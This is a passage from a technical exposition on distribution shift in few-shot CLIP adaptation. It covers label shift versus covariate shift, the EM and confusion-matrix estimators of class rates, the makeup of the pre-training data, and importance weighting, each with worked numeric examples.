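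The forest images also help. Among 16 images of each class, the expected number of dark images in total is 16 under label shift and about 21 under covariate shift. With a cutoff at 19, the error rates fall to 13% and 10%. Reducing both to about 5% requires about 31 images per class, or 62 labels, more than the K-shot protocol provides.

A user needs fewer labels if the target images are drawn at random, because the sample can then also be used to estimate the class rates. About 25 labels are enough to distinguish a forest rate of 0.644 from one of 0.90 with the same 5% error rates. Labelling the images on which the two explanations disagree most takes even fewer. Among light images, forest makes up 20% under covariate shift and 69% under label shift. If a user labels ten light images and concludes label shift when at least five show forest, the conclusion will be wrong about 3% of the time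 under covariate shift and 5% of the time under label shift.

These numbers understate how hard the real problem is, because an embedding has hundreds of dimensions instead of one bit, and the actual shift may be neither label shift nor covariate shift. They also apply only when the labels come from the target. If the adaptation sample comes from somewhere else, its labels describe only the source.

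### When both assumptions hold

The correction formula also shows when the choice makes no difference. Label shift leaves $p(y\mid x)$ unchanged if, at every input, all the classes possible there have the same ratio $q(y)/p(y)$. With two classes whose rates change, the ratios differ, so $p(y\mid x)$ stays the same only if no input can come from both classes. With more than two classes, some can overlap. For example, if red wolves and white wolves both become twice as common, a picture that could show either, but no other class, keeps its class probabilities.

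When the classes are almost perfectly separated, the two assumptions give nearly the same predictions for most images. In the forest example, the correction multiplies the odds of forest by nine, which lowers a 99.9% probability of pasture only to 99.1%. The assumptions therefore disagree mainly about ambiguous images. Even with perfect separation, however, some covariate shifts are not label shifts. If more of the forest images show snow, each image keeps its label, but the distribution of images within the forest class changes.

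Classes may be fully separable in full-resolution images $x$ but not in their CLIP embeddings. Label shift has the advantage of carrying over from images to features, as Tasche (2022) points out in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*. If a feature $z$ is a function of $x$, then $p(z\mid y)$ depends only on $p(x\mid y)$, so label shift in the images is also label shift in the features. Covariate shift may not carry over, as the XOR example showed, so if both assumptions hold for a set of images, only label shift is certain to hold for their embeddings.

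### Does the class cause the image?

Choosing between label shift and covariate shift without labels requires knowledge from outside the data. In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) draw this knowledge from the direction of cause and effect. They assume that the mechanism by which a cause produces its effect stays the same however common each cause is.

If the input causes the label, $p(y\mid x)$ describes the mechanism, and a change in the inputs should be covariate shift. In gene splicing, for example, the cell's machinery may be the same across species even though the genetic sequences differ. If the label causes the input, $p(x\mid y)$ describes the mechanism, and a change in class rates should be label shift. For example, someone who intends to write a 7 produces an image of a 7, and if people start writing more sevens, each one should look much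 the same as before.

Storkey, in the book edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, warns that a model of $p(y\mid x)$ can perform well in a stable setting whichever way causation runs, so good performance there is no evidence that the model will perform well after a shift.

As Schölkopf and colleagues state, the argument assumes that nothing unobserved influences both cause and effect, and that a change in how common the causes are gives no reason to expect a change in the mechanism. Both assumptions are doubtful for images. The region where a satellite picture was taken affects both which crops farmers grow and what a field of a given crop looks like. *RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical example. During the COVID-19 epidemic, treatment protocols, the ages of the infected and the virus itself changed as the share of positive cases did. This means $p(x\mid y)$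 probably changed along with $p(y)$, even though diseases cause symptoms.

Broad classes cause a similar problem. "Cropland" covers both wheat fields and rice paddies, so if rice becomes more common, the images within the class change even though wheat fields and rice paddies look the same as before. This is label shift if wheat and rice are separate classes, but not if both are labeled "cropland".

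Annotators choose a label by looking at the image, so the label also depends on the image. If a hospital starts sending more borderline tissue slides to the pathologist who labels them, covariate shift describes the change better than label shift, even though tumours cause the slides' appearance. Assuming label shift because classes cause images is therefore a reasonable default when the classes are narrow and their rates have plausibly changed, but knowing how the images were selected is better evidence.

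### Estimating the new class rates

The correction needs the target's class rates, $q(y)$, which the user rarely knows. Two standard methods estimate them from unlabelled target images, and both assume label shift.

Saerens and colleagues use expectation maximisation (EM), an iterative method for fitting a model when some variables are unobserved. It starts from the source class rates, $q^{(0)}(y)=p(y)$, and repeats two steps. The first applies the correction formula to each of the $N$ target images $x_k$, using the current estimate of the rates:

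$$q^{(s)}(y\mid x_k)=\frac{\frac{q^{(s)}(y)}{p(y)}\,p(y\mid x_k)}{\sum_{y'}\frac{q^{(s)}(y')}{p(y')}\,p(y'\mid x_k)}.$$

The second averages the corrected probabilities to get the next estimate:

$$q^{(s+1)}(y)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}q^{(s)}(y\mid x_k).$$

In the forest example, the estimated forest rate starts at 0.5 and rises to 0.644, 0.731 and 0.783 over the first three rounds. It reaches 0.88 after ten rounds and converges to 0.90. The first-round value, 0.644, is the covariate-shift answer, because that round averages the source probabilities without changing them. Running the method to convergence amounts to assuming label shift instead.

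EM needs reasonably accurate source probabilities $p(y\mid x)$, so an overconfident classifier can make its estimates inaccurate. Stopping at a local maximum of the likelihood, which Saerens and colleagues also warn about, should not be a concern here, because the log-likelihood is concave in the class rates and any local maximum is also global. A more likely problem is that the classifier barely separates the classes, which leaves the likelihood almost flat.

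The other method inverts the confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier predicts each class for examples of each true class. Saerens and colleagues treat it as the existing standard. Lipton and colleagues rediscovered it, proved guarantees for it and called it Black Box Shift Estimation. The user first runs the classifier on held-out labelled source examples and records the matrix $C$, whose entry $C_{ij}$ is the share of examples with predicted class $i$ and true class $j$. Next, the user runs the classifier on the unlabelled target images and records the share $\mu_i$ that it assigns to each class. Under label shift, the classifier makes the same errors within each class as before, so

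$$\mu_i=\sum_j C_{ij}\,w_j,\qquad w_j=\frac{q(y=j)}{p(y=j)}.$$

Solving these equations gives the ratios $w_j$, which can be used in the correction formula or as weights for retraining. In the forest example, the equations are $0.4w_1+0.1w_0=0.74$ and $0.1w_1+0.4w_0=0.26$. The solution is $w_1=1.8$ and $w_0=0.2$, so the forest rate is $1.8\times0.5=0.9$.

This method works with inaccurate or badly calibrated classifiers. Besides assuming label shift, it requires that every target class also occurs in the source and that $C$ is invertible. $C$ is not invertible if the classifier cannot distinguish two classes at all.

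Saerens and colleagues compared the two methods on Ringnorm, an artificial dataset with 20 features and two classes. They trained a small neural network on 500 examples of each class and tested it on sets of 1,000 in which the proportion of the first class varied. The table gives percentages averaged over ten runs.

| True rate | EM estimate | Confusion-matrix estimate | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy, EM | Accuracy, true rates known |
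|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.7 | 18.1 | 90.1 | 93.6 | 94.0 |
| 30 | 33.0 | 34.4 | 88.6 | 89.9 | 90.0 |
| 50 | 49.2 | 49.0 | 87.0 | 86.9 | 87.0 |
| 70 | 66.8 | 64.8 | 89.2 | 89.8 | 90.2 |
| 90 | 85.6 | 80.9 | 88.5 | 91.6 | 92.0 |

Both methods underestimate how much the rates have changed, but even a rough estimate gives most of the available gain in accuracy. The confusion matrix method does worse, possibly because Saerens and colleagues computed the matrix on the training set, where a classifier usually looks more accurate than it is. The experiment satisfies label shift by construction, so it shows how well the estimators work when their main assumption is true, but not how often that assumption holds.

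A K-shot user has hardly any labelled images to spare for a confusion matrix. Reusing the adaptation sample is a bad idea, especially with a Tip-Adapter cache, which stores those images. Holding out 16 images per class is not much better. In the forest example, the classifier might well classify 11 of 16 forest images and 3 of 16 pasture images as forest, which would give an estimated forest rate of 1.1, above the maximum of 1.

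The guarantee that Lipton and colleagues prove does not help with samples this small. For a constant $c$, $n$ labelled source examples, $m$ unlabelled target examples and $k$ classes, they bound the squared error of the estimated ratios by

$$\|\hat w-w\|^2\le\frac{c}{\sigma_{\min}^2}\left(\frac{\|w\|^2\log n}{n}+\frac{k\log m}{m}\right),$$

where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $C$. The bound applies only if $n>80\log(n)/\sigma_{\min}^2$. With balanced classes, even a perfect classifier has $\sigma_{\min}=1/k$, so $n$ has to be about 2,500 for two classes and over 90,000 for ten. The method may work with far fewer examples, but the theorem does not promise it.

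Both papers also provide a test for whether the class rates have changed. Saerens and colleagues use a likelihood ratio, which on Ringnorm detected the change in all ten runs at every rate except 50%, where it correctly found none. Lipton and colleagues compare the classifier's predictions on source and target. Neither test can distinguish label shift from covariate shift. In the forest example, the share of dark images rises from 50% to 74% under either shift, and with enough images both tests would detect a change in class rates. The forest rate does rise in both cases, but the estimate of 0.90 that follows would be wrong under covariate shift.

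Under covariate shift, the user should instead average the source probabilities over the target images, which gives 0.644. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) also describes an equivalent estimator that weights the labelled source examples by $w(x)=q(x)/p(x)$. In the forest example, the weights are 1.48 for dark images and 0.52 for light ones, and the weighted forest rate is also 0.644.

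Averaging requires calibrated probabilities, and Tasche shows that the user cannot avoid this by substituting a yes-or-no classifier. In his example, the inputs of the two source classes follow bell curves centred at 0 and 1.5, both with variance 1, and 30% of source examples belong to the second class. The target inputs follow a single, wider bell curve centred at 2.5. Averaging the full probabilities gives a target rate of about 0.76 for the second class. If the user keeps only the best source classifier's predictions and assumes that each is as reliable in the target as in the source, the estimate is about 0.63, because covariate shift no longer holds once the input is reduced to one bit.

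### Mixtures of the two shifts

Real shifts may combine both kinds. One assumption that allows this is factorizable joint shift, which He and colleagues proposed. It requires that

$$q(x,y)=a(x)\,b(y)\,p(x,y)$$

for some functions $a$ and $b$. Covariate shift is the case where $b$ is constant, and label shift the case where $a$ is constant. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited*, proves that every such shift is equivalent to a label shift followed by a covariate shift. The corrected class probabilities are proportional to $b(y)\,p(y\mid x)$, as in the label-shift formula, but $b(y)$ generally no longer equals $q(y)/p(y)$.

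This flexibility makes the assumption useless without further information. Let $r=b(1)/b(0)$ be the factor by which the shift multiplies the odds of forest for any image. With 74% dark images, $r=1$ is covariate shift and gives a forest rate of 0.644, while $r=9$ is label shift and gives 0.90. Other values of $r$ also match the 74% exactly, and together they produce every forest rate between 0 and 1. The old rule remains best when the forest rate is between about 0.39 and 0.83.

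Tasche's 2026 paper shows that every round of EM produces such a mixture, a combined shift that has the newly estimated class rates and reproduces the target inputs exactly. In the forest example, shifts with class rates of 0.644, 0.731 and 0.783 all fit the unlabelled images perfectly, so a perfect fit does not confirm label shift.

Tasche's 2022 paper on joint shifts proves that, for two classes, $p(x,y)$, $q(x)$ and $q(y)$ together determine a factorizable joint shift. An outside figure for the class rates $q(y)$ can therefore identify the shift if this assumption holds. If a forestry survey puts the forest rate at 75%, $r$ must be about 2.1. A light image then has a 34% chance of showing forest, and the old rule is still the best. But with two classes, if the distribution of the feature and the class rates both stay the same, the only factorizable joint shift is no shift at all, so the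 assumption cannot describe the change in $p(y\mid a)$ in the XOR example.

Garg and colleagues relax label shift in another direction. Their relaxed label shift allows any change in class rates but only a small change within each class:

$$\max_y D\big(p(x\mid y),\,q(x\mid y)\big)\le\epsilon$$

for some measure of distance $D$ between distributions. They concede that a finite sample can hardly verify this for small $\epsilon$.

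The effect of a small violation of the label shift assumption depends on the classifier. Suppose the true forest rate in the target is 0.90, but forest there is slightly lighter, so that 75% of forest images are dark instead of 80%. The overall share of dark images is then 69.5% instead of 74%, and inverting the confusion matrix gives a forest rate of 0.825. The method divides the 4.5-point error by 0.6, the difference between the shares of dark images in the two source classes. If a weaker feature had shares of 60% and 40%, the method would divide by 0.2, and the same 4.5-point error would change the estimate by 22.5 points.

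Garg and colleagues tested the relaxed setting on 14 datasets, including satellite images from different regions and years and tumour slides from different hospitals. They resampled the target data to change the class rates, which gave 560 source-target pairs, and evaluated 13 methods that use unlabelled target data. Popular methods often beat a classifier trained only on source data when the class rates stayed the same, but did worse than it when the rates changed severely.

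Their remedy is to balance the source classes, balance the target images by predicted class during training, and then apply the label-shift correction with estimated rates. This often added 2 to 10 points of accuracy when class rates changed a lot, and made less than half a point of difference when the rates stayed the same. The images within each class had changed too, so the result is encouraging for the correction, although the gain comes from the balancing and the correction together. But Garg and colleagues changed the class rates by sampling on the label, so their benchmark does not test the case where class rates change only because the mix of inputs does, which is where the correction did damage in the forest example.

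## Why pre-training data and the target differ, and why a few examples do not settle the target

A CLIP user can look through the adaptation sample but not the pre-training data. Those data are vast, and Brahma, Roy and Biswas (2025) point out in *Prompt Tuning Vision Language Models with Margin Regularizer for Few-Shot Learning* that they are not public, so nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly which classes and kinds of image they contain. Researchers instead study public collections of image-caption pairs and train CLIP models on them. From here on, "source" means the pre-training distribution unless the adaptation sample is named.

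### Where the images and captions come from

*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu et al., 2024) examines five public collections. The smallest, CC-3M, has captions without proper nouns. YFCC-15M comes from the photo-sharing site Flickr, where users write their own titles and tags. LAION-400M takes its images from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and captions them with the alt text that page authors wrote. LAION's makers then kept only the pairs that an existing CLIP model scored as a good match. This removes a lot of junk but may also remove kinds of image that CLIP doesn't recognise.

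Udandarao and colleagues searched these collections for 4,029 concepts, mostly class names and other nouns, from 27 test sets. They counted an image-caption pair towards a concept if the caption contained the word and an automatic tagger found the concept in the image. Over two-thirds of the concepts in the classification datasets were extremely rare. Much the same concepts were rare in collections of very different sizes, and the correlations between the collections' concept counts ranged from 0.63 to 0.97. The rarest concepts included eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird, so the web has little data on fine-grained types. On a new test set of the 290 rarest concepts, 40 CLIP models scored up to 20 percentage points lower than on ImageNet, although the gap was smaller for larger models.

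These counts are less informative about satellite images and medical scans, because they count concepts, not kinds of picture. EuroSAT's classes include forest and river, and the web has many ground-level photos of both. "Forest" can therefore have a high count even if hardly any of those photos look like EuroSAT's satellite images. The usual evidence that satellite and medical images are scarce is CLIP's poor performance on them, which could have other causes.

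### How the contents affect accuracy

ImageNet-trained models typically lose about 12 points of accuracy between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, while OpenAI's CLIP models lose about 6. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, looked for the cause. More accurate models tend to do better on shifted test sets too, so they measured effective robustness, which subtracts this tendency:

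$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f)\big).$$

Here $\beta$ is the accuracy on the shifted test set that ImageNet-trained models typically reach at a given ImageNet accuracy. Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet images and trained the same image encoder on them with either the captions or the class labels. The resulting models were about equally robust. Only changing the training images made a large difference, so they concluded that CLIP's robustness comes from its training distribution.

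They did not identify which property of the distribution matters. Near-copies of the test images in the web data seem to explain only a small part of CLIP's accuracy on sketches. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, found that LAION-400M contains near-duplicates of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch. CLIP classified 69% of sketches correctly when LAION-400M contained a near-copy, and 35% when the closest image was very different. The researchers then removed 8.3 million pairs, so that the remaining images were no more similar to the sketches than ImageNet's photographs are. When they retrained the model on the remaining pairs, its accuracy on sketches fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%, while an ImageNet-trained model with the same ImageNet accuracy would be expected to reach about 14%.

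Removing the closest matches leaves most other drawings in place, so this is weaker evidence than it looks that CLIP can generalise from photographs to drawings. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand and trained classifiers to separate photographs from renditions (sketches, paintings, clip art and the like). Renditions made up at least 7.9% of a deduplicated LAION and at least 6.4% of a pruned collection from the 2023 study. The researchers then trained CLIP from scratch on four collections of 57 million pairs each and measured accuracy on test sets from which they had removed images of the wrong kind.

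| Training pairs | Share of renditions | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | close to 0 | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random LAION sample | about 8–14% | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| 13 million renditions, rest photographs | 23% | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million renditions, rest photographs | 28% | 38.6% | 42.1% |

It helps here to distinguish coverage (whether the source contains a kind of input at all) from density (how common that input is). Accuracy on renditions more than doubles when their share of the source rises from almost none to roughly a tenth, but doubling or tripling the share after that adds only one to three points. The comparison is imperfect because the random sample also contains many images that the classifiers could not classify. The photograph classifier also had a precision of 98% on validation images, so the share given as "close to 0"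 is not quite zero, and as many as a million of the 57 million images could be something other than photographs.

For individual concepts, density matters over a much wider range. Udandarao and colleagues found that average accuracy rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of a concept's frequency $n_c$ in the pre-training data:

$$\mathrm{acc}(c)\approx a+b\log_{10}n_c.$$

If $b$ were 10 points, going from 1,000 to 10,000 images of a concept would add 10 points, and the next 10 points would take another 90,000 images. The trend held without the 50 million training pairs most similar to the test sets, and for models trained on 30 million synthetic pairs. The trend might instead arise because rare concepts are harder to recognise, since a wormsnake, for example, has to be told apart from other snakes. The synthetic pairs have a different mix of concepts, so that result makes this explanation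 less likely but doesn't rule it out. The experiment with renditions is stronger causal evidence because the researchers changed the training data themselves.

*Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) extends this to combinations of concepts. It uses pointwise mutual information, $\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$, which is high when two concepts appear together more often than their separate frequencies would predict. On synthetic images showing an ImageNet object with something else, CLIP's accuracy had a correlation of 0.99 with this quantity. It must be a correlation over averages of many images, since a single prediction is either right or wrong. It means that CLIP can do poorly on a common object in an unusual setting, as it can on a rare object.

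*Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) tests combinations of objects that never occur together in the pre-training data, although each object occurs separately. How often the individual objects occur predicts how well CLIP does on these combinations. A combination missing from the pre-training data is therefore less of a problem when its objects are common there.

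Most of this evidence comes from LAION, an imperfect stand-in for OpenAI's data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023) compare OpenAI's model with one trained on LAION. Both have the same architecture and were trained on about 400 million image-text pairs. They score almost the same on ImageNet (63.4% and 62.9%), but OpenAI's model scores 7 points lower on ImageNet-Sketch and 10 points higher on ImageNet-A. A user therefore can't assume that a kind of image common in LAION was equally common in OpenAI's data.

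### Captions and labels

Covariate shift requires $p(y\mid x)$ to be the same in source and target, but the pre-training data contain no labels $y$. Each image $x$ comes with a caption $t$. If the encoders could produce any score at all, CLIP's training loss would be lowest when the score of a pair equals, up to a constant,

$$\log\frac{p(x,t)}{p(x)\,p(t)}=\log\frac{p(x\mid t)}{p(x)}.$$

Putting the class texts $t_1,\dots,t_C$ into the softmax cancels $p(x)$ and leaves

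$$p_{\text{CLIP}}(y=i\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid t_i)}{\sum_j p(x\mid t_j)}.$$

An ideal CLIP model would therefore compare how common an image is among images captioned "a photo of a dog" with how common it is among images captioned "a photo of a sofa". The resulting class probabilities match the target's $q(y\mid x)$ if the target's classes are equally common and the images people caption $t_i$ are the same mix as the images the dataset's makers label $i$, but the second condition can easily fail.

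Suppose pictures of dogs on sofas make up 2% of the images with a dog caption and 0.1% of those with a sofa caption, because people who photograph a dog on a sofa usually write about the dog. The ideal model gives "dog" a probability of $0.02/0.021$, or 95%. That answer is wrong for a furniture shop that labels every picture of a sofa "sofa", so this part of the shift is concept shift.

In Fang and colleagues' Flickr data, the ImageNet class name appears in the title of 51.6% of the images, and in the title, description or tags of 93.8%. One image labelled "drake" is titled "Reflected Duck". The 93.8% probably overstates how often captions and labels agree on the web as a whole, because ImageNet's makers found candidate images by searching for the class names. Udandarao and colleagues used a word search and a tagger to look for concepts shared by image and caption, and found none in between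 5% (LAION-400M) and 36% (YFCC-15M) of pairs, depending on the collection.

For ordinary objects, the damage seems limited. Fang and colleagues also searched the YFCC captions for ImageNet class names, used the matches as labels and discarded the rest of the text. Pre-training on the images alone and then fine-tuning on these labels gave about the same accuracy as training CLIP on the full captions.

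Specialised classes differ because their names may not occur in captions at all. Brahma and colleagues compared zero-shot CLIP with MaPLe, a method that learns prompt vectors for both encoders from a few labelled images, on small tasks that each included only some of a dataset's classes. One of their examples has five classes, so guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Dataset | Zero-shot CLIP | MaPLe, a few labelled images |
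|---|---|---|
| mini-ImageNet (everyday objects) | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Aircraft (aircraft models) | 81.0% | 79.8% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 47.7% | 75.5% |
| Omniglot (handwritten characters) | 28.1% | 77.8% |
| ISIC (skin lesions) | 22.4% | 32.0% |
| MSCOCO, with placeholder class names | 18.6% | 53.1% |

MSCOCO consists of everyday photographs, the most common kind of image in web collections. CLIP fails on it in Brahma and colleagues' test because they did not have the class names and used placeholders. Low zero-shot accuracy therefore doesn't show that a kind of image is missing from the pre-training data.

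The accuracy gained from a few labels gives a rough hint about what CLIP lacks for a task. On Omniglot, accuracy rises by 50 points although the encoders' original weights stay frozen, which suggests that CLIP's features already distinguished the characters and that it mainly lacked names for them. On ISIC, the same method gains only 10 points, so the visual features are probably poor. The gain on EuroSAT falls in between. These comparisons are only suggestive, because prompts in the image encoder can also change the features, and some tasks need more labels than others.

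The Aircraft result also needs care because CLIP does well when it has to separate only a few aircraft models. *Label Shift Aware Adaptation for Online Zero-shot Learning with Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training* (Han, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports a zero-shot accuracy of 24.4% on all 100 models in the dataset. Fine-grained types are hard to classify mostly because they resemble other types.

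### What 160 images leave open

Khan, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) describe the problem in *Confidence-calibrated covariate shift correction for few-shot classification in Vision-Language Models* as covariate shift between the pre-training distribution and an "underspecified target distribution". They don't define the phrase, but it probably means that a few examples are compatible with many different target distributions.

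Suppose a user has 16 labelled images for each of EuroSAT's 10 classes, and an image encoder that produces 512-dimensional embeddings. These 160 images are too few to determine even a crude description of the target, such as its mean and covariance. After subtracting the mean, 160 points span at most 159 directions, so the sample variance is zero in at least 353 directions, whatever the target looks like. A full covariance matrix has $512\times513/2=131{,}328$ free entries, while the sample contains only 81,920 numbers. A method that inverts this matrix must therefore add an assumption, for example that every direction has some minimum variance.

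The problem also occurs in low dimensions. If 1% of the target images were taken in snow, a random sample of 160 would include none of them 20% of the time. The uncertainty is greater within a single class. If none of 16 forest images shows snow, up to 17% of the target's forest images could still be snowy, at 95% confidence.

Few-shot adaptation can still work because a classifier needs only the boundaries between classes, not the whole target distribution. The text encoder already provides an initial estimate of those boundaries.

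A small random sample from the target can differ from it by chance. Khan and colleagues also describe such random differences between small subsets of the same data as distribution shift, but there is no shift to correct. The remedy is more images or stronger assumptions.

"Underspecification" has another meaning in machine learning. D'Amour and colleagues used it in 2020 for a training procedure that can produce many models which are equally accurate on held-out data but behave differently in use. Suppose forests in the labelled images are always dark and rough in texture, and pastures are always light and smooth. One training run might produce a model that relies on brightness, and another a model that relies on texture. Both models would do equally well on held-out images from the same place, but the one that relies on brightness would fail in winter, when snow makes the forests bright.

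If the examples come from the target distribution, more of them would reveal the target's covariance, but they would not help the user choose between brightness and texture, because the two always agree in that distribution. That choice requires images on which they disagree, such as forests in snow. A K-shot user may have both too few images to describe the target and several ways of fitting them that perform equally well on a held-out set from the same source.

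### Does web-scale data cover the target?

Khan and colleagues call covariate shift "inherent" in adapting models such as CLIP, because the feature distributions of pre-training and target data differ by definition. Han and colleagues instead argue that large models learn from so many sources that the pre-training distribution could effectively cover the target, which would make label shift the main problem. Neither group measures what the pre-training data contain.

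Khan and colleagues are right that the input distributions differ, since no user's images are distributed like a crawl of the web. But a large difference need not do much harm. The pre-training distribution is also far from that of mini-ImageNet, yet zero-shot CLIP reaches 99% accuracy on its small tasks. Khan and colleagues' experiments don't directly test how much harm the difference does. On PACS, Office-Home, VLCS and DomainNet, they adapt the model on one domain and test it on another, which measures the gap between the adaptation sample and the target, not between the pre-training data and the target.

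Han and colleagues' premise about coverage is plausible for many targets. LAION contains millions of renditions, and experiments with them removed show that CLIP uses them. The premise remains untested for satellite and medical images.

Covariate shift can remain even when the pre-training data cover the target. Suppose satellite images make up 0.1% of the pre-training data and all of the target. The pre-training data then cover the target, but the importance weight $q(x)/p(x)$ averages 1,000 over the satellite images. This would not matter with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, because the model would learn the right answer for every kind of input in its training data. CLIP does not meet these conditions. The relation between concept frequency and accuracy that Udandarao and colleagues found suggests that CLIP learns rare concepts poorly even when they are present in its pre-training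 data.

The claim that label shift is the main problem has less support. Han and colleagues assume that all classes were equally common in pre-training. This assumption fits badly with the long tail in the data, but it has some justification because the frequency of a caption cancels out in the formula for an ideal CLIP model. Their correction raises accuracy on ImageNet from 68.8% to 71.3% with the ViT-B/16 image encoder. But ImageNet's evaluation set contains 50 images of every class, so if classes were also equally common in pre-training, there is no label shift and the correction should change nothing.

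The gain must therefore have another explanation. CLIP may predict some class names too often, perhaps because they are more common in its training data. The correction as printed would lower those classes' scores, because it divides by the estimated class rates, whereas the standard formula multiplies by them. If this is a label shift from a long-tailed source to a balanced target, the assumption of equal class rates in pre-training is wrong.

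On EuroSAT, whose classes are also close to balanced, the same correction raises accuracy from 41.4% to 45.6%. More than half of the predictions are still wrong, so label shift can't be the main problem. Rare inputs, class names used differently in captions and poor visual features could all contribute. One could measure how much the inputs matter with the method from the 2024 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, by training a classifier to recognise satellite images, counting them in LAION, and then training CLIP with and without them.

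## Importance weighting

If only the distribution of inputs has changed, a user can correct for the change by importance weighting, which means counting some labelled examples more than others. If cloudy images will be three times as common in use as they are in the adaptation sample, each labelled cloudy image should count three times. From here on, "source" again means the distribution that the labelled examples come from, which for a CLIP user is usually the adaptation sample's distribution.

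### The weighting identity

Take the risk under the target distribution, replace $q(y\mid x)$ with $p(y\mid x)$, and multiply and divide by $p(x)$:

$$R_Q(h)=\int q(x)\sum_y q(y\mid x)\,\ell(h(x),y)\,dx=\int p(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,\ell(h(x),y)\,dx=\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[w(x)\,\ell(h(x),y)\big].$$

Covariate shift leaves $p(y\mid x)$ unchanged, so the target risk equals the source risk with each loss multiplied by $w(x)=q(x)/p(x)$, where $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are the source and target input densities. This requires $p(x)>0$ wherever $q(x)>0$.

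Suppose 20% of source images and 60% of target images are cloudy, and a land-use classifier misclassifies 30% of cloudy images and 5% of clear ones. Its error rate is 10% in the source and 20% in the target. The weights are $0.6/0.2=3$ for cloudy images and $0.4/0.8=0.5$ for clear ones. The weighted source error is $0.2\times3\times0.30+0.8\times0.5\times0.05=0.20$, which equals the target error rate and can be computed without labelled target images.

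To train a classifier this way, the user minimises the weighted average loss over the $n$ labelled examples, $\frac1n\sum_i w(x_i)\,\ell(h(x_i),y_i)$. The identity holds for any loss function, so some methods for calibration and prediction sets use the same weights.

### When weights help

Suppose the true relation is $y=x^2$ and we fit a straight line by least squares. Source inputs are uniform on $[0,1]$, while the target has density $2x$, so $w(x)=2x$. With unlimited data, the unweighted fit is $x-\tfrac16$, and its mean squared error on the target is $1/180$. The weighted fit is $1.2x-0.3$, with a target error of $1/300$, which is 40% lower. However, the weighted line does worse at small inputs, which raises the source error from $1/180$ to $1/100$. Weighting helps on the target because a line cannot match $x^2$ everywhere, and the weights reduce its errors at large inputs, which are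 more common in the target, whereas a quadratic can match $x^2$ exactly and needs no weights.

Shimodaira proved the general result in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. He judges weights by the expected Kullback-Leibler loss, a measure of how far the predicted probabilities are from the true ones. The density ratio $q(x)/p(x)$ is the best weight for large samples if no setting of the model's parameters reproduces $p(y\mid x)$, but equal weights are best if some setting does.

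Feng and Tian (2024) explain in *Lecture 3* of a short course on transfer learning why a model that can express the true label probabilities needs no importance weights. They use the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. At every input, the true probabilities minimise the expected log loss, so a model that outputs them minimises the risk under any distribution of inputs, including the source and the target. The source inputs must still vary enough to determine the parameters, since examples at a single $x$ cannot determine the slope of a line.

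In that case, weights only add variance. Suppose the labels in the quadratic example contain noise of variance $\sigma^2$. For large $n$, this noise adds about $3\sigma^2/n$ to the target error of an unweighted quadratic and about $3.43\sigma^2/n$ to that of a weighted one. For the straight line, weights remove $1/180-1/300=1/450$ of error by improving the fit, but add about $0.4\sigma^2/n$ through noise. If $\sigma^2=1$, they lower the line's target error only above about 180 examples.

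Choosing a model complex enough to express the true $p(y\mid x)$ is difficult in practice. Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008) argue in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation* that very complex models have huge variance, so the user has to look for one that is complex enough but not too complex. Cross-validation, the usual tool for finding it, is itself biased under covariate shift. The problem is acute in few-shot adaptation. A linear classifier on CLIP's frozen embeddings may well be too simple to express $p(y\mid x)$, and a sample of 160 images gives little evidence about which richer model would do better.

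### The cost in examples

A few heavily weighted examples can dominate the weighted average, which then behaves like an average over a much smaller sample. A common rule of thumb puts the effective sample size at

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{\mathbb{E}_P[w(x)^2]}.$$

The weights average one over the source, so the mean squared weight is one plus their variance. For the cloud weights, the mean squared weight is $0.2\times9+0.8\times0.25=2$, so 1,000 labelled images have an effective sample size of 500. In the line example it is $4/3$, so 1,000 examples have an effective sample size of 750.

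The cost rises very quickly with the size of the shift. Let the source be a bell curve with variance one in every direction, centred at zero, and let the target be the same curve moved by a vector $m$. Then $w(x)=\exp(m\cdot x-|m|^2/2)$, and

$$\mathbb{E}_P[w(x)^2]=e^{-|m|^2}\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{2m\cdot x}\big]=e^{-|m|^2}e^{2|m|^2}=e^{|m|^2}.$$

For $|m|=2$, the mean squared weight is 54.6, so 1,000 examples are worth about 18. Small shifts in many features can reduce this number further. If each of 512 independent features moves by 0.1 standard deviations, then $|m|^2=5.12$, the mean squared weight is 167, and 1,000 examples are worth about 6. A 16-shot EuroSAT sample, which has 160 images, would be worth about one image. The mean of a single feature over those 160 images has a standard error of 0.08 standard deviations, so the user could easily miss a shift of 0.1 in any one feature.

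CLIP's features don't follow independent normal distributions, so this example illustrates how the effective sample size shrinks with dimension but doesn't estimate it for any real dataset. The rule also doesn't account for which images the classifier gets wrong. If it misclassifies only images with small weights, the weighted average is more stable than $n_{\text{eff}}$ implies.

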